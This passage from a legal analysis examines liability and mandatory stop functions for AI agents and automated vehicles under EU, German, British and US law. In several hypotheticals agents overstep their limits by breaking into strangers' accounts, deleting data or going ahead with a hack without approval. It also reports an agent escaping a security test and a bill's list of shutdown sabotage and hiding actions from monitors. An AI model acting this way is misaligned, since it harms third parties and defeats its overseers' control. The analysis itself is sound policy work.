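The new code also lets people act before they suffer damage. Under Article 272, a person threatened by a dangerous thing may require its guardian or owner to take the necessary measures. If the guardian does nothing, a court can authorise the threatened person to take them at the guardian's expense, and in an emergency the person needs no authorisation. If software counts as such a thing, a distributor that noticed Firm A's agent trying its passwords could demand that Firm A halt the agent. The distributor would have a legal right to have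 the agent interrupted without becoming responsible for it. It is much less certain whether "necessary measures" would ever include breaking into Firm A's server to stop the program.

### The European Parliament's two operators

The European Parliament adopted the resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* in October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution asked the European Commission to propose a regulation and included a draft, which gave "operator" a wider meaning than usual.

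A frontend operator "exercises a degree of control over a risk" connected with the system and benefits from its operation. Firm A and Firm B fit this description. A backend operator continuously defines the features of the technology and provides data and essential support. The provider will often fit this description. If the backend operator was also the producer under the Product Liability Directive, that directive would normally apply to it instead.

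The draft defined control as "any action of an operator that influences the operation of an AI-system". Such an action could determine the system's input, output or results, or change how it works. Firm B took many such actions when it gave its agent a goal, a budget and a set of accounts, so it had control in this sense on the night of the break-in, although it could not have halted anything. Pressing a stop button would also count, but having one is not an action. The definition therefore does not easily cover a cloud host that could have switched off the server but never touched it.

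The ability to stop an agent might have mattered later, when the operators divided the compensation among themselves. As in French law, the victim could have claimed the whole loss from any operator, but the operators would then have shared it according to their degree of control over the risk. A provider that could suspend any customer's agent within seconds would have struggled to argue for a small share.

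Operators of high-risk systems, which an annex would list, would be strictly liable. They could not avoid liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously, and only force majeure would excuse them. Compensation would be limited to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses, and insurance would be compulsory.

The operator of any other system would be liable unless it proved that it was not at fault. It could show either that someone had activated the system without the operator's knowledge, despite all reasonable precautions, or that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all available updates. These requirements do not include a means of stopping the system, though monitoring would achieve little without one.

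For AI, the draft also reversed the result of the French stolen-car case. If an outsider tampered with the system and the victim could not find the outsider, or the outsider had no money, the operator would have had to pay compensation, even if it had completely lost control of the agent.

The Commission did not take up strict liability for operators. In 2022 it instead proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have left national fault rules in place and helped claimants with presumptions about fault and causation. It announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. In July 2025 Andrea Bertolini, a law professor, delivered a study to the Parliament's legal affairs committee that argued for returning to the 2020 idea. According to the French law firm DDG's *Legal Analysis of the Study "Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability"* (2025), Bertolini found the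 withdrawn proposal vague and procedurally complex. He recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, placed on the single entity that "controls the AI system and economically benefits from its ...".

A single operator would give victims one obvious defendant and spare insurers from covering the same risk twice, but it is hard to decide who that should be. DDG says that the study equates the operator with the provider "and/or" the deployer, the EU AI Act's term for whoever uses a system under their own authority. Both control a hosted agent and make money from it. The Parliament's approach avoids the choice by letting the victim sue either one and leaving the provider and deployer to settle their shares, but this may require a second lawsuit.

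### When the ability to send an update creates liability

The EU did adopt a rule that attaches consequences to an ability, in its new law on defective products, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The directive treats software as a product. Its recitals say that the developer of an AI system should count as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, or from its failure to supply an update that was within its control and needed to keep the product safe. Control covers what the manufacturer does to the product or allows others to do, as well as the mere ability to supply updates, directly or through someone else. A provider that could have fixed a dangerous fault but didn't is therefore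 in much the same position as one that sent out a faulty update. Prighter's *Recital 31*, which reproduces a passage of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, confirms that missing security updates can trigger this liability.

This ability extends the period for which the manufacturer answers for the product's safety, which can add to its liability, but it does not make anyone liable by itself. The victim still has to prove a defect, a type of damage that the directive covers and a causal link between them. A manufacturer without the ability remains liable for defects that were there from the start. The directive therefore applies the interruption test without its "only if", since lacking the ability is not a general excuse.

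A similar rule based on the ability to stop an agent would be easy to write. A provider that kept the ability to suspend an agent could not defend itself by saying that the dangerous behaviour developed after delivery. The rule would change little for many hosted agents, because a provider that can update an agent can usually disable it with an update.

Treating every unused stop like a neglected update would be harsh, because updates correct a fault over days or weeks, whereas a stop may have to work within seconds. Providers might also remove the ability to stop an agent if having it made them liable. For updates, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act limits that temptation by requiring manufacturers of the products it covers to handle security faults. A rule on stopping would need a comparable duty to include a stop.

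Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, its residents cannot sue a private company directly under the directive, but courts there must still interpret existing national law in line with it as far as the national law's wording allows. The directive also allows national liability on other grounds, and recital 9 gives the example of operators' strict liability for harm from genetically modified organisms. A member state that wanted an AI custodian could try to create one on that basis.

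### A booking agent under the three rules

Suppose a travel firm offers its customers a booking agent from an outside provider. The provider runs the agent on its own servers and updates it every week. The travel firm configures which hotels the agent searches and how much it may spend, and has told it to keep trying until it finds a room. The travel firm can pause its own agent from a control panel, and the provider can suspend the agent for everyone.

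At three o'clock one Sunday morning, when nobody at either company is watching, a customer asks for a room in a full hotel. Elena, who has never dealt with either company, has a reservation there that she booked through an online travel diary. The agent breaks into her diary account, cancels the reservation and deletes the account, including her family photographs. Elena pays €900 for another hotel and €600 to have the photographs recovered.

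Under the Emirati rule, Elena would first have to persuade the court that the agent is a thing that needs special care. The code then presumes that the owner is the guardian, which suggests the provider. The provider would reply that guardianship had passed to the travel firm, but the provider still runs the agent and can change it at any time. The travel firm set the task and arguably exercises control through the provider. Both could have stopped the agent, so the ability to stop it does not help the court choose between them. Abdou's version would make the travel firm liable as the business exploiting the agent. The firm could answer that the break-in was a programming error, and if the court agreed, Elena would have to turn to the provider or the guarantee fund.

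Under the Parliament's 2020 draft, the travel firm is the frontend operator. The provider is probably a producer as well as a backend operator, in which case product liability law would cover it instead. Booking hotels is unlikely to be on the list of high-risk uses, so the travel firm would avoid liability by proving that it had been diligent. The draft presumes sufficient care during operation if a firm "actually and regularly monitored" its system and reported irregularities to the manufacturer. Checks during office hours might therefore be enough, even if nobody was awake at three in the morning. Elena might also be unable to recover her hotel bill, because the draft covers economic loss of this kind only where it results from significant harm to her personal interests.

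Under the Product Liability Directive, the provider is the manufacturer and has kept control, since it can update the agent at any time. An agent that breaks into strangers' accounts is very probably defective. Elena can claim the €600, because the directive covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover the €900, which is a purely financial loss. The travel firm would normally owe nothing under the directive, but it might also count as a manufacturer if it had presented the agent as its own product under its own name.

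Now suppose neither company could halt the agent mid-task. Under the Parliament's draft, the travel firm would still be an operator because it configured the agent. Under the directive, the provider would still have control because it could send updates, and Elena could list the missing stop function as another defect. Only the Emirati rule might give a different result. Without a control panel, the travel firm would look a little less like the person in actual control, so the provider would find it harder to show that guardianship had passed to the firm.

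## Automated vehicles: people whose job is to be able to stop the machine

When the booking agent broke into Elena's account, either company could have stopped it, but nobody was watching. Lawmakers faced much the same problem when they allowed driverless cars on public roads. Germany requires each car to have a supervisor who can switch it off remotely. Britain allows a person to sit behind the wheel, able to take over at any moment, and mostly frees that person from criminal liability for how the car drives. In both countries, an injured pedestrian's compensation does not depend on whether anyone could have stopped the car.

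### Germany: the supervisor can stop the car, but the keeper pays

In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), to allow cars that drive themselves within an approved area. Engineers call this Level 4 automation, on a scale from 0 to 5. A car that reaches the limits of what it can handle must stop in the safest place possible and switch on its hazard lights. The Act calls this the minimal-risk state. It is an example of a safe state, in which a halted system causes no further harm and leaves no dangerous task half done.

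Instead of a driver, the car has a technical supervisor, a human being who can deactivate it during a journey and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor must:

- assess any manoeuvre the car proposes when it cannot continue lawfully, and approve it if the data allow a judgement and it would not endanger traffic;
- deactivate the self-driving function immediately when the car signals that this is necessary;
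- assess signals about the condition of the car's equipment and take any safety measures they call for;
- contact the passengers immediately if the car goes into the minimal-risk state, and take the measures needed to keep traffic safe.

All these duties begin when the car sends a signal or has already stopped. The car must be able to operate without constant supervision. But if it fails to detect its own mistake, it sends no signal, so the supervisor is able to stop it but is given no reason to.

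The Act also requires the car to enter the minimal-risk state by itself if its radio link to the supervisor fails. Passengers can deactivate the car at any time. The supervisor can always stop the car, but if the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would put someone in danger, the car must stop instead.

If a driverless shuttle hits a cyclist in Germany, the cyclist can claim compensation from the shuttle's keeper, roughly the person or firm that runs the vehicle on its own account. Here, that is the transport company. The keeper is strictly liable for injury and property damage, except in cases of force majeure. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a study by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), errors in the automation do not normally count as force majeure because they are part of the risk of running the vehicle.

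If the shuttle sent no signal before the accident, the company pays and the supervisor probably does not. If it did send one but the supervisor had fallen asleep, the supervisor may be liable as well as the company. If the radio link had failed and the shuttle did not stop as it should, the company pays even though nobody there could have intervened.

The supervisor is liable only if the cyclist proves that the supervisor was at fault. German law presumes that an ordinary driver is at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. The remote supervisor is therefore in a better legal position than the driver, which seems right because the supervisor sees less and has less time to react.

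German law also has a rule for stolen cars, the situation in the French case. Someone who uses a vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and consent is liable in the keeper's place, but the keeper remains liable too if its own fault made that use possible. The keeper can therefore be released from liability because another person has taken the vehicle, but not because a radio link has broken.

Germany has thus combined strict liability with a capacity duty, which is a legal duty to have a working means of interruption regardless of who is later liable. The keeper must make sure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks. It may not do without a supervisor to save money, and doing so gives it no defence.

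Germany has little experience with these rules so far. In April 2026 the federal vehicle authority told the research service that no vehicle had a Level 4 operating permit, although many cities were running trials. The rules also assume a professional keeper. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, note that a private person could hardly fulfil the keeper's duties. The bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of such cars for the foreseeable future.

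### Britain: immunity for the person behind the wheel

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a role called the user-in-charge for a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it because an authorised self-driving feature is running. A user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. If the car runs a red light while she reads a newspaper, she is not guilty, even though she could have pressed the brake. At least in criminal law, the Act gives the opposite result to the interruption test.

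The immunity does not cover her own condition or qualifications, so she may still commit an offence by being drunk. It also ends if the car signals that she must take over and the time to do so runs out.

A rule like this could discourage people from intervening. If a user-in-charge sees a danger and grabs the wheel, she becomes the driver and might be guilty of an offence that the car had made almost unavoidable. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* therefore extends the immunity to what follows from the earlier self-driving, unless her driving after she takes over falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

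Responsibility for how the car drives passes to an authorised self-driving entity, such as the manufacturer, as Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* explains. If the car can travel with nobody in charge, a company licensed as an operator must also oversee it, according to the law firm SHMA. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 proposals the Act largely follows, wanted the operator's staff to respond to alerts rather than drive, and wanted the operator to maintain and insure the vehicles and report accidents. The exact duties depend on regulations.

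An older statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs the victim's compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays without proof of fault and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

Much of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has not yet taken effect. The section defining the user-in-charge was not in force when the Act became law in May 2024, and the official text marks some provisions as prospective. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. The person behind the wheel cannot rely on the immunity until it takes effect.

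The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will not protect everyone who sits in a car that steers itself. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. If a car is safe only because someone is ready to brake, that person is still its driver. The best-known fatal crash of a self-steering car involved one that relied on someone being ready to brake.

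### Tempe, 2018: could the safety driver have stopped the car?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road, with her hands near the wheel and her foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency.

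The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
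| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", ignoring her earlier positions after each change | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
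| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The operator looked up too late to prevent the crash. An attentive driver could have seen Herzberg clearly once the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact and about 243 feet from the crash site. The NTSB estimated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped in time.

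This estimate looks cautious, because it subtracts the car's whole stopping time from the time to impact, even though a braking car takes longer to reach the point of impact. At 44 mph and with the braking force the police measured, the car needed about 70 feet to stop, which left roughly 2.7 seconds to react. American road designers commonly allow drivers 2.5 seconds to notice a hazard and begin braking. An attentive driver would therefore probably have avoided the crash, or at least hit Herzberg at a much lower speed, but there was little time to spare.

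Vasquez had a working brake and a duty to intervene, and she would have had enough time to do so if she had been watching. She meets even the strict version of the interruption test. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television show, and the camera showed her looking down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time.

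Nobody else at Uber could have reached the brake in those seconds. But the company had made several decisions that left Vasquez as the last safeguard. Its software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's training for safety drivers did. The software would not brake hard if doing so would only make a crash less severe. About five months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car. Supervisors could have watched the camera recordings but rarely did.

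Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance somewhat, but even slowing the car without avoiding the collision might have saved her life.

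Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. Polk (2019), the chief prosecutor of a neighbouring county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before. Her office found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum prison sentence of one year (ABC15). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

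Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona. Because of the settlement, no civil court decided whether the company was liable or how much Vasquez's failure to brake mattered. Uber, which had designed the test, did pay the family, but the criminal conviction went to Vasquez, who was meant to stop the car.

### The moral crumple zone and the limits of watching

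In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts focused on the mistakes of operators or pilots who had only limited control over a complex automated system.

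Vasquez fits the description only in part. Her brake worked, she probably had time to use it, and streaming a television show was a serious breach of her duties. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, calls this surprising because the NTSB also accepted that people monitor automation poorly. However, the NTSB does not assign legal fault, and US law keeps its reports out of civil damages trials.

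Research cited by the NTSB on air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants has found that people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times in self-driving mode. After so many uneventful trips, her attention was likely to drift even without a phone.

Automation bias is a related problem, in which people rely on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events the aid failed to report, and sometimes followed its advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid monitored better.

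Many laws nevertheless depend on human supervisors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require that officials be able to override the algorithm or have a meaningful part in the decision. Green concludes that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, and that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms because a human appears to be in control. He would require agencies to present evidence that their proposed oversight works before they use an algorithm.

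The policies Green studied concern decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, and an official usually has longer to think than a driver, so his conclusion should not be applied to every emergency stop. Supervision can also improve. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its cars, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB thought the second person and the attention monitoring began to address the problem. It is fairer to blame a supervisor for missing something if the employer has taken such steps.

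### A responsibility gap, or a lack of meaningful control?

Some philosophers doubt that anyone deserves blame when an autonomous machine does harm. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that a person can be responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict it well enough and influence it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies what it does and the operator follows the instructions, so one of them is usually responsible when it goes wrong. A machine that learns after it leaves the factory can develop behaviour that neither could have predicted. Matthias concludes that nobody then has enough control to be fairly held responsible, and that society must either accept this gap or give up such machines.

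The argument fits the Tempe crash poorly. Uber could easily foresee that people would cross the road away from a crosswalk, and its engineers had chosen to suppress braking. The argument is stronger when an agent causes harm in a way nobody had imagined. Even then, a firm may know that its agent could break into something, though not what or how, and negligence law often requires no more foresight than that.

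Matthias thinks the responsibility gap affects legal liability as well as moral blame. The German keeper rule is a good reason to doubt this. Under this rule, a transport company can owe an injured cyclist money because it chose to run a risky vehicle for its own benefit, whether or not it could have predicted the accident. It may be unjust to punish the company or call it careless, but the law can make it pay without doing either, so the gap that remains is mainly about blame.

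*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for the kind of control that would make someone responsible. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. Being able to press a button does not by itself meet either condition.

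Uber's car failed the tracking condition because everyone involved wanted it to avoid pedestrians, but it did not respond to Herzberg as one. As for tracing, Vasquez had been trained and knew her job, but the engineers and managers presumably knew more about how the braking worked. On this account, much of the responsibility therefore lies with them, even though only Vasquez could have braked.

Under this account, a stop alone does not give either of the two manufacturers meaningful control. Firm A had a working stop but lacked meaningful control, because its agent broke into a distributor's system, which the firm presumably did not want. A firm without a stop might have more control if its agent could only order from approved suppliers. A court would find the account difficult to apply because it would need to decide whose reasons count and how well the system must respond to them. The account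 is more useful for designing a system than for deciding who owes the customer $50,000.

### What carries over to software agents

The German division of roles would fit the cases of Firm A and Firm B. Both would pay as keepers of their agents, and Firm B would also break the law by running an agent that nobody could stop. Firm A's night manager would be liable only if he had been careless in his duties, for example by ignoring an alarm. This would make him less likely to become a crumple zone, and the firm would have a reason to give him a job that a person can do.

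German law also helps victims get evidence. The keeper of a self-driving car must record its position and speed, the commands it receives from outside, and each intervention by the supervisor. An injured person can demand the data needed for a claim. An equivalent rule for agents would help the customer whose reservation disappeared.

Copying the rule that the supervisor acts on the machine's signals would be unwise. An agent that breaks into a computer may be working exactly as programmed, with no fault to report. In the Singapore working group's example, the agent recognised that its hack needed approval and went ahead without asking. The alarm should therefore come from a separate program that monitors the accounts and network traffic. That program should be able to halt the agent by itself, since some software tasks finish before a person could react. A general duty of human oversight,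 such as the one in the EU AI Act, does not solve that problem unless the person has time to act.

Stopping is also simpler for a car than for an AI agent. A car stopped at the roadside with its hazard lights on is usually safe, though a car stopped on a railway crossing is not. A purchasing agent that halts after cancelling one order and before placing the next may leave a factory without parts. Its designers would have to define a safe state for each kind of task, and the agent would sometimes need to finish or reverse a step before stopping.

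A self-driving car in Germany also stays within an approved area, has a number plate and carries insurance. A firm can similarly restrict its agent's permissions, but an agent with internet access can reach strangers almost anywhere, and they may not know whose agent it is. Individuals already use agents, such as the Australian who wanted a place in an exercise class. They could hardly employ a supervisor, so the provider would probably have to supply one or build in an automatic stop.

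The largest gap is in the type of loss covered. The German keeper pays for injury and property damage, the usual results of a car crash. If a legislature copied this rule without extending it to purely financial loss, the customer in the purchasing example would receive nothing under it from either firm.

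## Laws that require a stop function: the EU AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

The EU AI Act will require human supervision for many uses of AI, much as Germany does for driverless cars. In the United States, a vetoed Californian bill would have imposed a similar duty on large developers, and a pending federal bill would impose one too. Such a duty would burden Firm B, which had no way to stop its purchasing agent, more than Firm A. None of these measures gives the stranger who lost $50,000 a right to compensation, so the stranger would have to bring a claim under another law and use the breach as an argument.

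### Who must build the stop and who must use it

The AI Act's requirements for a stop function apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and dispatching ambulances, and Annex I covers AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Buying components is on neither list, so Firm B could run its agent in Europe with no stop function without breaking these rules.

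Suppose instead that a private ambulance company uses an agent to rank emergency calls and send out vehicles. The provider must design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. *Article 14*, an official European Commission text of the EU AI Act's oversight provision, requires that these people be able to monitor the agent, override its decisions and interrupt it with a stop button "or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

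To stop in a safe state, an agent that dispatches ambulances would have to hand the queue to human dispatchers and show them which vehicles were already on the road. If it just froze, callers would be waiting for ambulances that nobody had sent. The Act does not define a safe state, and it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider has some room to argue for a more limited stop.

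The ambulance company is the deployer. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employee who needed a manager's approval to press the stop button would probably not have enough authority. Under Article 26(5), as Perez explains, the company must also monitor the agent and suspend it if it has reason to consider that the agent may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when everyone is following the instructions. It must then inform the provider or distributor and the national authority that supervises AI products.

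Suppose the dispatchers notice on Monday that the agent has classed three strokes as minor complaints since an update. The company now has a reason to suspend it. If the managers keep it running to save on staffing, and a man who has a stroke on Tuesday waits fifty minutes for an ambulance, the company has broken its duty.

Perez objects that the deployer itself decides whether it has reason to act. The provider writes the instructions that guide the monitoring, and the deployer cannot inspect the model. These are good reasons to doubt that a company will suspend its agent in time. They matter less in court afterwards, where a judge can ask what the dispatchers had seen and what a reasonable company would have concluded from it.

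The provider's duties can also pass to another firm. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens when a firm rebrands a high-risk system, modifies it substantially, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If a reseller offers the dispatch agent under its own name, the reseller must supply the stop, even though the developer still runs the model on its own servers. The developer owes the reseller information and reasonable technical access, but Perez notes that these obligations are aimed at certifying the system rather than stopping it. The duty can therefore move to a firm that is less able to fulfil it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*, the firms may agree otherwise when only the name has changed.

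The reseller can still cut the connection between the model and the ambulance radios, which would stop the agent from sending more vehicles. Cutting a connection would be less useful against an agent that had already started tasks on other companies' machines.

No public authority can operate the stop function directly. A national authority can have an unsafe system disabled, but only through the rules for removing products from the market, which can give the operator up to fifteen working days to act. Perez also points out that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

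None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, whose recitals mention late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the next year, however, the ambulance company has no duty under the Act to be able to stop its own agent.

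### From a broken duty to a claim for damages

The AI Act provides for fines and complaints to the authorities, but not for damages. National law determines what compensation, if any, a victim of a breach can recover.

In France, breaking a statutory duty is ordinarily a fault in itself, so the stroke patient would not have to prove that the ambulance company was careless. German law holds a person liable for culpably breaking a statute if the statute is meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so the patient would have a good argument. A customer whose production line stood idle would have a weak argument, even if the Act classed purchasing agents as high-risk. Courts elsewhere may treat the breach as evidence of negligence, but not as conclusive proof.

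The patient must also show that the breach caused the harm. This is fairly easy if the company saw the problem on Monday and carried on, but much harder if the complaint is that the agent had no stop. If nobody noticed the misclassified strokes, nobody would have pressed a stop button, so its absence made no difference. Firm B could make the same argument about its purchasing agent, since Firm A had a stop and the outcome that night was the same.

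The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew, would under certain conditions have let courts presume a causal link if a provider had not designed a high-risk system for human oversight, or if a deployer had not suspended one when it should have. The new product liability directive is a partial substitute for claims against the provider. It requires courts to presume that a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. Once Article 14 applies, a dispatch agent without a stop would probably be presumed defective, but the patient would still have to establish causation.

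### California's "full shutdown"

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training, the operation of the model, and the operation of every derivative under the developer's control. Some operators of large computing clusters would have needed a shutdown capability too. Developers would have had to set out in advance when they would use the shutdown, and consider whether a sudden halt might disrupt critical infrastructure.

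Under the bill, the developer alone would have decided when to order a shutdown, and no official could have required one. The duty would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded and controlled themselves. Public officials would have enforced the bill, and victims would have had no claim of their own under it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because a law aimed only at the most expensive models could miss smaller ones used in risky settings. That concern is reasonable for agents. The harm in the purchasing example came from what the agent could access, and a cheaper model with the same passwords might have caused the same harm.

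### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let a public official order a stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. It would apply to companies that operate an AI system and offer it to others, if the system was developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. It would not cover Firm A and Firm B, because they only use an agent for their own purchases, but it might cover their supplier.

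A covered company would have to maintain the ability to:

- stop the model from producing any output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the whole system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident is covered if the system sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction, hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or escapes human control. It is also covered if unintended conduct by the system kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

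The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would then check this. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill's definition of losing control might not cover the purchasing agent's break-in to the distributor's system. The definition requires the system to pursue a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, but the agent was pursuing the goal its operator had set, by means that nobody wanted. The bill gives examples that might still cover the break-in, such as disobeying instructions in a "high-stakes context", but a company's lawyers would contest each of them.

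The AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing is another weakness. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the sponsors announced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test. The posted draft, dated 13 July, about a week before that disclosure, excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. The bill excludes it only in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the company could argue that the exclusion applied anyway.

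The bill creates no private liability and leaves victims' existing claims in place. The government would collect the penalties. In many American states, however, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the type of accident that happened and protect the type of person who was harmed.

Railway law once went further by letting an injured worker sue under safety statutes. In 1893 Congress required interstate trains to have brakes that the driver could work from the engine, and later statutes required other safety equipment. In *Texas & Pacific Railway v. Rigsby* (1916), the Supreme Court allowed a claim under these laws by a worker who had fallen because of a defective handhold, although Congress had not expressly provided for one. American courts have since become much more reluctant to infer such claims, so a person harmed by an AI agent that nobody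 could stop cannot rely on having one.

H.R. 9917 is not law. According to Perez, it was before the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection in early October. Unless both chambers pass it before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Seven binding stop rules in forty instruments

Perez looked for stop requirements in forty AI laws, standards and company policies from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. He counted binding provisions that gave someone the power to order a halt, or that required someone to carry one out or make one possible. He included provisions for halting a service even if the underlying system kept running, but not those for suspending a single user. He also counted enacted laws that were not yet in force.

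Only seven instruments qualified: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Some have little to do with dangerous agents. The Californian act, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a running AI system.

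The figure of seven in forty makes such rules look rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all deal with much the same problem. Another eleven are technical standards, company commitments or international principles, most of which cannot bind anyone. Without those two groups, the figure is seven in sixteen. Perez also leaves out traffic law, including Germany's requirement that every driverless car have a supervisor. More importantly, he finds that none of the forty explains how several parties should coordinate a stop, what records they must keep or when the system may run again.

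Korea and Vietnam let public officials halt a running system, which the EU allows only indirectly. Under Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency might order a company to use a function it does not have. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, did not fill this gap.

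Vietnam's 2025 AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns duties more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension.

### Four questions about a power to stop

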